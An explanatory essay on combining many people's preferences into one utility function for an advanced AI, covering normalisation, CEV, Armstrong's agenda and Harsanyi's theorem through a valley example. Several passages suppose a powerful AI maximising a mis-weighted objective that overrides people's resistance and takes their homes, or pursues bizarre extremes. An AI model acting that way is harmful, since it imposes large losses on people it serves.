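# Combining many people's preferences into one utility function for an advanced AI, and the risk of extreme trade-offs

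## What it means to give an AI one utility function for many people

Preference aggregation combines many people's wants into a single ranking or score that can guide a decision. Economists and philosophers have long studied it as a question about governments, but it also arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that once an AI's decisions affect more than one person, somebody has to decide how to reconcile any disagreements among them. One proposed answer is to work out what each person would want on reflection, combine those wants into one utility function, and have a very capable AI maximise it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against maximising aggregate preferences, but identifies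 the idea as one of four assumptions behind the dominant practice in the field.

A small example shows how the proposal works. Ana, Ben and Cara live in a valley, and an AI must decide whether to build a dam there, clear the land for farms or make a park. Ana likes the dam best, then the farms, then the park. Ben ranks them in the opposite order. Cara likes the farms best and the park least, with the dam somewhere in between.

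Under the proposal, the AI first idealises each person's preferences by working out what that person would want with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding. If Ben wants the park only because he believes a rare heron nests there, and none does, the AI should go by what he would want once he knew. (The best-known scheme of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on humanity's idealised preferences where they agree.) The AI then combines the three people's preferences into a single function, the aggregate objective. Finally, it maximises that function by taking whichever option scores highest. Each step can fail in a different way. The AI could misjudge what Ben would want, understand all three people perfectly but weigh their preferences wrongly against one another, or pursue a slightly faulty objective so hard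 that the small fault does great harm.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) works out the second and third steps for a real decision, how to allocate donor hearts. It represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on the features of an outcome, rescales every list to the same magnitude, and averages them. Scoring an outcome with the averaged weights gives the same number as averaging the stakeholders' own scores, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. The method uses preferences as elicited, without idealising them, and covers a single medical decision, whereas the proposal for a very capable AI would apply the same arithmetic far more widely.

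### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a comparison in which someone finds one option "more desirable or choice-worthy" than another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*). An outcome is a way things could turn out, such as the dam, the farms or the park. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with given probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of the park and a 30 per cent chance of the dam. Almost everything an AI could do is a lottery, because it can rarely be certain of the result.

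A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that a consistent agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities over possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. If Ben's utility is 0 for the dam and 10 for the park, the lottery just described has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) credits Antoine Arnauld with introducing the averaging in the seventeenth century and Daniel Bernoulli with replacing money with utility in the eighteenth.

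In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit such a rule if they satisfy four axioms, which LessWrong's *VNM theorem* lists in short form. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, Ben either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if he prefers the park to the farms and the farms to the dam, he prefers the park to the dam. Continuity requires that when one outcome lies between two others in his ranking, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to him as the middle one. Independence requires that replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize he likes at least as much, and leaving the rest alone, does not make the lottery worse to him.

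The proof also gives a method for finding the numbers. Ben's worst outcome, the dam, gets 0 and his best, the park, gets 10. If he is indifferent between getting the farms for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the park and a 30 per cent chance of the dam, the farms get 7. The same method gives Ana 10 for the dam, 6 for the farms and 0 for the park. Cara gets 10 for the farms, 4 for the dam and 0 for the park.

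These numbers represent more than a ranking. Ben's step up from the dam to the farms is worth 7 and his step from the farms to the park is worth 3, so he would choose the farms for certain (7) over an even chance of the park or the dam (5). Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) explains that, in general, comparing the sizes of two steps amounts to comparing two fifty-fifty gambles. Ben's choices therefore determine the ratios between differences in utility, but not the zero or the unit, since the 0 and the 10 were chosen freely. If u is Ben's utility function, 10u + 3 describes him equally well. It gives the dam 3, the farms 73 and the park 103, so the farms are still seven tenths of the way from worst to best, and Ben makes the same choices. *Pinpointing Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares utility in this respect to time and position, which also need a chosen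 unit and starting point before they can be expressed as numbers.

There are two serious doubts about the numbers before anyone adds them up. The first is that real people may not satisfy the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences can be incomplete and their values incommensurable, and they deny that rationality requires anyone to conform. A defender can reply that only idealised preferences need to be consistent, but this is a further assumption. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* rightly lists it separately from the more modest claim that utility functions are often a useful model of people as they are. The second doubt is about what the numbers mean. Harsanyi reports an objection by Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls that numbers built from lotteries measure only attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Ben's 7 for the farms might show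 that he would enjoy them, or only that he hates risking the dam.

### The missing common unit

The simplest way to combine the three people's preferences is to add their numbers. The table shows the sums on the scales just constructed and again after a change to one person's scale.

| | Dam | Farms | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Cara | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | 14 | **23** | 10 |
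| Sum with 10u + 3 for Ben | 17 | 89 | **103** |
| Sum with Ana's numbers times ten | **104** | 77 | 10 |

On the original scales, the AI clears the land for farms. Rewriting Ben's function u as 10u + 3 makes it choose the park, which Ana and Cara both like least. Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten instead makes it build the dam. Neither change alters anyone's preferences or the choices they would make. The added 3 has no effect on the AI's decision because it raises all three sums equally, but the multiplier changes the decision. Harsanyi likewise notes that a utilitarian can ignore where each person's zero lies but cannot add utilities "unless all of them are expressed in the same utility units".

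The first row of sums is no more neutral than the others, because its scales also came from a convention, that everyone's worst outcome is 0 and everyone's best is 10. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, another LessWrong post, describes two people arguing over scales. One claims that his favourite outcome wins by 2001 to 1003. The other complains that he inflated his numbers, divides them by a thousand, and finds that her own favourite wins by 4 to 3. Their preferences alone don't determine which scale is right, but anyone who builds such an AI must choose one.

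The problem remains even when the AI serves only one person. The same post gives the example of someone who prefers C to B and B to A but doesn't know how strongly: C is either twice as far above A as B is, or ten times as far, with equal probability. She must choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of C and otherwise A. If the step from A to B counts as one unit under both hypotheses, the lottery has the higher expected utility, 1.2 to 1. If the step from A to C counts as one unit instead, B has the higher expected utility, 0.3 to 0.2. An AI that is unsure what Ben would want on reflection faces the same problem, so the first step of the proposal needs a common unit as much as the second does.

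None of this makes comparisons between people impossible. Harsanyi's example is giving a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most, and he thinks such judgements can be mistaken without being meaningless. Such judgements need information from outside the utility functions. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) observes that nothing in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory depends on comparing people, so it would be odd if the theory supplied a method for doing so. Harsanyi's theorem, the main argument for adding utilities, doesn't supply one either. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises it, the theorem yields a weighted sum, and the comparisons between people enter through the weights. Normalisation, the rescaling of people's functions so that they can be added, is an attempt to choose those weights by rule.

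The weights matter because they determine who gets their way. *VNM expected utility theory* makes this point in a heading, "Sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare". In the valley, multiplying Ben's numbers by more than about 5.3 gives him the decision, whether or not the park would do him much good.

### Why power makes a weighting error worse

A town council that overcounted Ben in the same way would do limited damage, because it would consider only a few plans, and Ana and Cara could campaign, sue or refuse to move. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* makes the same comparison using the example of a bare majority that would mildly enjoy seeing the minority hurt. In ordinary politics such a majority drops the idea, since persecuting 49 per cent of the population risks civil war and the majority barely cares. If a sufficiently powerful AI carried out the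 plan, the majority would no longer have to sacrifice or risk anything. Russell defines power, for a machine built to pursue a fixed objective, as the ability to achieve that objective regardless of what others want or do, so Ana and Cara's resistance would do little to stop a machine with that power.

A capable AI also considers many more options. Suppose it still uses 10u + 3 for Ben and finds a fourth outcome, a larger park that takes in the land under Ana's and Cara's houses. On the original scales, Ben puts this at 12 and the two women put it at −8 each, for a total of −4, the worst of the four. With Ben's numbers enlarged, the total is 123 − 16 = 107, which beats the ordinary park's 103. If the original scales were the right ones, the mistake about Ben lowered the total by 13 points when the AI had three outcomes to choose from (10 instead of 23). With the fourth, it lowers the total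 by 27, even though the objective is the same.

*Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, describes the general pattern, in which the highest-scoring option tends to be an extreme one that looks bizarre to the people who wrote the objective. Its standard example is an AI with the goal of making humans smile. The AI makes people happy while it has few options, but once it has enough, it scores higher by filling space with microscopic smiling faces. People who check an objective by imagining its results will find this hard to foresee because, as Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* suggests, they tend to think of normal policies that they would like.

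Russell (2014) gives a reason for the pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*: a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Ana and Cara are in the aggregate objective, so Russell's point doesn't apply to them directly. But a person with a very small weight is nearly left out, and the AI will take almost anything from her for a modest gain to others.

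Researchers dispute how far to trust Russell's claim. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* finds it likely to hold when maximising drives the included variables to unusual values, and less obviously true when they need only take plausible ones. An AI that maximises a total over everyone is in the first situation. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that we should expect extreme values only when the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty would probably deter an AI from some drastic plans, but it seems a weak protection against this error because the AI would weigh the risks with the same faulty numbers. It would give a chance of ruining Ana a tenth of the weight it gives an equal chance of ruining Ben.

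### Extreme trade-offs

The larger park is an extreme trade-off, which is a choice that imposes a very large loss on some people because another claim has even more weight in the aggregate objective. Such a choice may be right or wrong, and some look right. When two patients need the only available heart, any allocation imposes a terrible loss on one of them, and giving it to the patient with more to gain is at least a defensible rule. Or suppose the dam would flood Ben's home but also prevent a flood from drowning a town downstream. Most people would probably build the dam, compensate Ben as well as they could, and see no mistake in the calculation.

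Other extreme trade-offs are artefacts of the method. We can identify them by asking what someone could cite to justify the loss to the person who bears it. For the dam, they could cite the lives of the people downstream, but for the larger park they could cite only a multiplier of ten that represents nothing about Ben. Choosing a unit by rule does not always prevent this. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a widely discussed normalisation under which one person with a sufficiently peculiar utility function outvotes billions of others, whatever he wants.

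The difficult cases lie between these. One person's stake might be enormous by any reasonable measure, and maximizing the total might still require more from everyone else than they could fairly be asked to give. In such cases the numbers may be accurate, and the dispute is about whether it was right to add them.

An obvious precaution is to cap the losses the AI can impose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives rules that maximise total welfare subject to bounds on the harm to any individual or group. A cap would stop the AI from taking Ana's and Cara's houses for the larger park. But if losing his home to the dam is as bad for Ben as losing theirs is for Ana and Cara, the same cap would also stop the AI from saving the town.

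## Working out what a person would want on reflection

A cap on losses, like a total, requires knowing how much each person stands to lose. In the valley, that information came from choices that Ana, Ben and Cara would make today, when any of them might be misinformed, as Ben was about his heron. The proposal is therefore to use what they would choose on reflection. *Preferences*, a dissertation by Vallinder, considers this idea as a guide for machine superintelligence and starts with how to determine what people prefer now.

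Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a reason to extrapolate what people want. It suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence with their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with the result. People today could be making equally large mistakes without knowing it. An AI that acts on what its makers would want on reflection has some chance of avoiding their mistakes.

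### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, is to have box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means using a detailed model of his mind to work out what he would want after changes such as learning where the diamond is.

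Yudkowsky imagines that people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about which box holds the diamond. Thinking faster would let the AI count conclusions he would reach after another week of thought. Becoming more the person he wishes he were matters when Fred has desires that he rejects. Suppose he decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but the AI can see in his mind that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of his volition. Growing up together matters because people form their views in company, and a model of Fred reasoning alone would leave out other people's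 influence on his decisions.

Arbital's later account extrapolates what a single person wants in three directions: more knowledge of the facts, consideration of more arguments, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. A companion entry, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, allows only valid arguments, because a superintelligence might also find things that change minds without being reasons, such as spinning spiral patterns that hack the brain. The standard of validity must also come from the person, so their present idea of a good argument limits where their reflection can go.

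Yudkowsky says an extrapolation can become unreliable through spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and no firmer prediction is possible, his volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance, he could not understand it at all. Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they give the AI reasons not to act. When spread and muddle are too great, it must not guess, but should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself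 down.

### Acting only where people agree

Even if the AI knew everyone's volition perfectly, it would still need a rule for what to do when volitions conflict. Under CEV, it acts only where they agree. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would, on reflection, not want to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. If people would still disagree about pizza toppings, it should not intervene in that choice.

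Agreement here is more than a headcount. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people whose wishes are neither muddled nor spread out, and whom others do not strongly oppose. A slight, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI therefore still has to compare how strongly different people want things, and it still lacks a common unit for doing so. (Arbital also considers a parliamentary version, in which people spend limited influence on the decisions that matter most to them.)

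Under the 2004 paper's proposal, an objection needs less support than a request, and spread, muddle and distance weaken objections less than they weaken requests. This is because ruling out one narrow range of futures leaves nearly everything else open, while steering into a narrow range closes off the rest. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not grasp. This might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

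In the valley, such a rule would protect Ana and Cara better than the sum did. The larger park would take their houses, and both object strongly and clearly, so Ben would find it hard to create agreement despite their objections. It is less clear what the rule implies about the dam that saves the town downstream. Ben can object to the dam as a specific thing the AI would bring about, but the townspeople can equally object to the specific future in which they drown. Whether a wish counts as a request or an objection depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing, and doing nothing is hardly neutral for an AI that could easily prevent the flood.

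Yudkowsky had doubts about the rule before he published it. He meant CEV as a starting procedure that humanity's volition could replace with something better, and requiring wide consensus would make a bad first version hard to replace. He therefore came to treat the rule only as something that might make the resulting world a nice place to live, and would include it in the starting procedure only if it did not make that procedure hard to replace. So the paper does not guarantee minorities a veto.

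CEV also aims at less than maximising an aggregate objective. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to find a good-enough solution, giving civilisation emergency first aid and leaving the rest to them. It can also help people whose preferences fit no utility function. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could offer her all three and see which she picked, or let her choose her own toppings and make sure none was poisonous. An AI that maximises a single utility function has to assign a value to her getting onions, even if that value reflects only the value of letting her choose.

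### Building a utility function for one person

In 2019 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong set out a research agenda that aims at a utility function for one person at one moment. He prefers utility functions because they tend to be stable, though he does not claim that people already have them. If an agent with inconsistent preferences gains the ability to modify itself, its preferences may drift, and nobody knows where they would settle. In its notes to a podcast about the agenda, the Future of Life Institute describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from evidence about a person. People supply the assumptions and the method, and the AI does most of the inferring.

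The process starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which compare situations that differ in one respect and ignore everything else. For example, someone may think that she would rather be rich than poor, or avoid an alley for fear of a mugger. Armstrong says people make these comparisons in mental models, the simplified pictures of the world that they think with. To identify these preferences, the AI must work out which of a person's internal states stand for "rich" or "alley". Armstrong would count a brain state as standing for an alley if knowing about it helps to predict facts about alleys.

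But a person has very few such comparisons in mind at any given moment. Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* therefore asks what she would think if something prompted her, such as an email or a friend's question. The prompt may raise a subject new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. It must be short and the first such prompt in perhaps a week, so that the AI has little chance to shape the attitudes it is trying to record. The post calls this a "minimum extrapolation" and the first tentative step of CEV. It asks what she would think about a new problem without first making her any wiser. Nobody could ask her every possible question, so the AI has to estimate most of the answers.

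Each partial preference has a weight for how intensely she holds it. The AI groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she has never considered. Her fear of a mugging might become an aversion to pain, violence and theft in any possible world. Armstrong expected standard machine learning to be able to do this. A reader of the agenda objected that someone can value conscious experience without knowing how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is conscious, and that generalising from examples would not settle it. Armstrong agreed that standard methods could not solve that problem, but he placed it in the earlier step of working out what her concepts refer to. There may not always be one right answer, because an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several, as Armstrong observes in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*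 (AXRP, 2022).

The AI then puts the extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them. Armstrong thinks adding them will produce compromises by itself, because two desires rarely conflict completely. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive games online. Even a preference that is outweighed stays in the sum in a weakened form. As *Synthesising divergent preferences* explains, keeping a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, but discarding preferences is risky because most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple.

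Last, the AI adjusts the weights for meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. Meta-preferences can also be about other meta-preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the method for handling this: the AI sorts all preferences by level and works from the top down. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong desire. For example, someone who loves a particular person can go on loving them despite a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour.

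### A grudge and a wish to be rid of it

Suppose Cara's numbers in the valley example reflect two preferences. The first is her love of the land. The dam would flood it, the farms would keep it in use, and the park would preserve it in a tamer form. The second is a grudge against Ben, which makes her want him to be disappointed. Based on the grudge alone, she scores each outcome at 10 minus Ben's number for it.

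| | Dam | Farms | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of the land | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Grudge against Ben | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | **13** | 8 |
| Sum with the grudge at 0.2 | 2 | **10.6** | 8 |
| Sum with the grudge at 1.5 | **15** | 14.5 | 8 |

With equal weights, rescaling the sums to run from 0 to 10 gives the same numbers Cara had before. But suppose she is ashamed of the grudge and would rather it had no part in her decisions. If this meta-preference is strong enough to cut the grudge's weight to 0.2, the park overtakes the dam, and her rescaled numbers become 0 for the dam, 10 for the farms and 7 for the park.

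The farms still have the highest total across the three people, but if the soil turned out to be unfit for farming, the change in Cara would decide between the dam and the park. On the same scales, the dam beats the park 14 to 10 with her old numbers, and the park wins 17 to 10 with her new ones. Ana and Ben cancel each other out, so the result depends on whether the AI sets the weight of Cara's grudge above or below 0.8. Ana could lose her dam because the AI slightly overestimated how much Cara disapproves of herself.

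Armstrong accepts that there are many defensible ways to carry out each step. He hopes they would all avoid disaster, because a strong general preference, such as one against killing everybody, would steer the result away from it. That seems plausible for an AI serving one person, but it is less reassuring when that person's utility function is one term in a sum, because a modest difference in a weight can then determine which of several people loses.

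A weighted sum can also impose an extreme trade-off within a single life. If one plan scores 5 on each of a person's two main concerns, and another scores 11 on one and 0 on the other, the sum favours the plan that abandons one concern entirely. Armstrong considered combining some preferences, especially those about what kind of person to be, with a smooth minimum. This function stays close to the lowest score, so it would favour the balanced plan. He thinks most people judge their own prospects more like this than by a sum, since they would consider a much shorter life very bad even if they also became richer.

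### Preferences about unfamiliar situations

One-step questions can concern heaven and hell, or what people should do if plants were conscious. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about such extreme situations, because people's concepts may be coherent only in familiar circumstances. For instance, people associate "natural" food with being healthy, traditional and non-polluting, but in a strange enough world, food could have any one of these qualities without the others. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* describes how such associations break down in situations morally far from our own, until some preferences become nonsensical. Other preferences rest on false predictions, such as the belief that reaching a goal will bring permanent satisfaction.

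However, people may hold these preferences most firmly, and a fixed discount can override a moderate conviction without stopping an extreme one from dominating. Suppose Ana is certain that nobody should ever copy a human mind, and the AI initially gives this conviction a weight of 100. She would also like cheaper medicine, with a weight of 20, and research on copied minds would provide it. If the AI divides the weight of her conviction by ten because nobody has ever copied a mind, it falls to 10, below the weight of cheaper medicine, and the AI copies minds despite her certainty that it shouldn't. But if a zealot's wish to save souls has a weight of a million, the same division leaves 100,000, which is still enough to override everything else he wants.

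Armstrong acknowledges that the person may be far more certain than the procedure allows, and he wants to keep the procedure's assumptions separate from hers. A defender could add that being certain about a situation is no evidence of understanding it. This reply is good when the conviction includes a prediction about how something would feel, but less convincing when Ana has adopted a principle because she expects that people will one day be tempted to abandon it for convenience.

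Another of Armstrong's precautions suits Ana better, which is to make the AI slightly averse to extreme situations where it is unclear what someone's preferences imply. *Models of preferences in distant situations* gives the example of a world of uploads, computer versions of people, that resemble the originals imperfectly. Human flourishing might have ended altogether in that world, so Armstrong suggests avoiding it without first settling what people would want there. The same objection does not apply to a future with spaceships, uploads and today's morality, because it is unfamiliar but not morally ambiguous. But Armstrong allows other considerations to outweigh the aversion, so it would protect Ana only if it were strong enough. Much of what a very capable AI could bring about would be unfamiliar, so these two settings might affect a large share of its decisions.

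### Why watching people is not enough

Armstrong looks at what goes on inside people's heads because he does not think an AI could learn their preferences from behaviour alone. He and Sören Mindermann gave a proof of this in 2018. In their framework, the AI explains someone's behaviour with a set of goals and a planner, the process that turns goals into actions, but it observes only the actions. Suppose Cara votes against the park every time. She may dislike the park and vote rationally. She may adore it and always do the opposite of what would serve her goals. Or she may have no goals and follow a rule of voting against parks. All three explanations predict the same votes, so observing more votes cannot show which is correct.

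Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this does not help, because explanations like these are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The more believable account, that Cara has sensible goals and ordinary human lapses in pursuing them, is likely to be more complicated because it has to specify the lapses. The AI therefore needs assumptions about how people go wrong that it cannot get from behaviour.

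CEV has this problem as well, because the AI has to separate what Fred believes from what he wants before it can ask what he would want if he knew more. Armstrong's solution is to define preferences as judgements within mental models. He admits that nothing in the universe forces us to use this definition, and he speaks of constructing a person's utility function, not discovering it. If he is right, Cara's brain doesn't contain a correct answer that anyone could use to check the AI's work.

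Some philosophers doubt that an AI's utility function should be built from preferences at all. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports growing criticism of the assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to the people who hold them. Armstrong's method avoids some of this loss, because a partial preference for honesty, located in a mental model, includes the person's concept of honesty and not just a record of which option she chose. But to add honesty to comfort in his weighted sum, the AI needs a rate of exchange between them, and Cara may not have one if some values are incommensurable, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest.

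### The ideal adviser and the person advised

Philosophers have long discussed a similar idea in ideal-adviser theories of what is good for a person. On these theories, something is good for Cara if a fully informed version of her would want it for her. In a 1994 critique, David Sobel questioned how this adviser could compare the lives open to Cara. Facts alone would not tell the adviser what each life was like from the inside, so she would have to live each one, and doing so would change her. An adviser who lives as a nun and then as a racing driver may judge both lives differently from one who lives them in the opposite order. Different fully informed versions of Cara could therefore give conflicting advice.

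Yudkowsky would treat the conflict as spread and have the AI leave Cara's options open. This is sensible if her informed selves disagree about a few things, but if they disagreed about most of what matters to her, the AI would have little to act on.

Sobel also worries that the adviser might look down on the person she advises. Having known much richer lives, the adviser might see Cara's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Cara would be better off dead. In a comment on Arbital's page, a reader proposes giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that Cara could acquire herself with enough time and resources. The adviser would then think Cara was misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how she could improve her life. This restriction is attractive, but it gives up much of what CEV was meant to offer, since the idealised people in Arbital's version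 know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does. Yudkowsky's rule about distance is a different defence, under which advice that Cara could not understand would carry some weight as a warning but very little as an instruction.

The order of reflection can matter even without new experiences. A person might define wisdom, let her wiser self revise the definition, and repeat this until the definition stops changing. Yudkowsky accepts that different initial definitions of volition could lead to different stable end points, and he is content with any that makes a nice place to live. But if Ana keeps her house at one end point and loses it at another, she has good reason to care which definition the programmers started with.

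Armstrong would keep reflection short, partly because people who think for very long may drift at random before they settle. But short reflection has similar problems. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone what she would pay for a small violin. Her answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the question accurately describes the violin as handmade. Her meta-preferences would have to determine which of these selves the AI should trust. Armstrong thinks the AI could ask only one or two questions before they changed her attitude and tainted further answers. A reader replied that the first answers might be the tainted ones, since we usually expect opinions to improve with thought. CEV relies on opinions continuing to improve over a great deal of reflection, while Armstrong's method gives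 up most of that improvement to reduce the risk of drift.

### Cruel and fanatical preferences

Reflection would probably remove some hostility. In an example from Arbital, a man wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. Another man wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motive is kindness, until he sees how bitter he is towards the people who wear them. Both men care enough about the truth to give up what they wanted.

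Someone who makes no such mistake has nothing to correct. Armstrong says that his procedure would filter out moral preferences that are factually wrong, but that an evil person's utility function would still be evil. He suggests removing hostile preferences in a separate step, before combining different people's functions. Meta-preferences do not solve the problem, because they can strengthen cruelty as easily as they weaken it. Suppose that Cara, instead of being ashamed of her grudge, despises herself for being too soft on Ben. If this raises the grudge's weight to 1.5, the dam scores 15 and the farms 14.5, so her idealised preference is now to flood the land she loves because Ben would hate it.

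Yudkowsky hopes that most people wish to be better than they are, though he describes his evidence for this as worthless intuition. He also expects hatreds to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, so their wishes conflict, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, reinforce each other. This might work for groups of similar size and strength. It offers less protection to a small minority that a large majority hates, and none to victims whose wishes the AI does not extrapolate.

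Yudkowsky himself describes such a case, in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to care about niceness. The rest might let anyone create conscious beings on a private computer and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also exclude the 20 per cent from the procedure. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He thinks programmers who did so would be taking over the world, and he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. His remaining protection is a Last Judge, a person who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI before it began.

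Fanatical preferences often depend on religious or metaphysical claims, which are harder to correct than a mistake about where a diamond is. If someone has a preference because he falsely believes that trees can think, Armstrong would make the preference conditional, so that it applies only if they can. An AI that is sure they can't think can then ignore the preference. But if the AI assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to a believer's doctrine of eternal torment, the believer's conditional preference still has some weight, and if the stakes are large enough, it would determine everything the AI did for him.

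## The argument for adding utilities

Suppose the AI has a utility function for each person, including the believer. It could add these functions, multiply them, or judge each outcome by the person who does worst in it. The main argument for adding comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which derives a weighted sum from conditions that look much weaker than utilitarianism.

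Each person's preferences between lotteries must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so must the AI's. Everyone, including the AI, must use the same probabilities. Finally, whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI must be indifferent too, a condition called Pareto indifference. It follows that the AI's utility function has the form

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

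where u₁ to uₙ are the people's utility functions, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights, and c is a constant that affects no choice. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to AI agents that serve several people, and points out that each person's weight is the same in every situation.

So far, a weight could be zero or negative. An AI that ignored Ana, or always opposed her, would still be indifferent whenever she, Ben and Cara all were. Requiring the AI to prefer whatever all three prefer would still let it ignore Ana, because Ben and Cara prefer anything that all three do. To make every weight positive, we need a stronger condition called strong Pareto. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the AI must rank it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the AI must rank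 it higher.

### Why the result is a sum

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves the theorem for two people with almost no mathematics. Suppose an AI is giving fruit to Ana and Ben. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we give each of them a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ana's utility for an apple is 0.6, which means that an apple is as good to her as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. Ben's utility for a strawberry is 0.8. The AI's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. It assigns 0.4 to the outcome where Ana gets a banana and Ben gets a coconut, and 0.6 to the outcome where Ana gets a coconut and Ben gets a banana. We want to find the value it assigns when Ana gets an apple and Ben gets a strawberry.

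If Ben gets a coconut either way, neither he nor Ana minds whether she gets the apple or the 60 per cent chance of a banana. The AI must be indifferent too, so an apple for Ana with a coconut for Ben scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ana with a strawberry for Ben scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

We can now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ana her apple and Ben his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ana her apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ben his strawberry and Ana a coconut. Each of them has an even chance of the fruit they want in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the AI must be too. The second toss scores half of 0.24 plus half of 0.48, which is 0.36, so the first must also score 0.36. Tails scores zero in the first toss, so heads, which gives both people the fruit they want,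 must score 0.72. This equals 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or Ana's utility times her weight plus Ben's utility times his.

The proof works for any numbers. The AI must value a coin flip at the average value of its two outcomes, and Pareto indifference requires it to value the flip equally whether two people's gains fall on the same side of the coin or on opposite sides. Only a sum of the people's utilities meets both requirements.

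An AI that combines utilities in some way other than adding them will sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Leaving Cara out, suppose the dam is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, the park is worth 0 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and a small reservoir is worth 4 to each. An AI that judges outcomes by whoever does worst scores both the dam and the park at 0, so it also scores a coin toss between them at 0. It builds the reservoir, which it scores at 4, although Ana and Ben would both prefer the toss, which is worth 5 to each.

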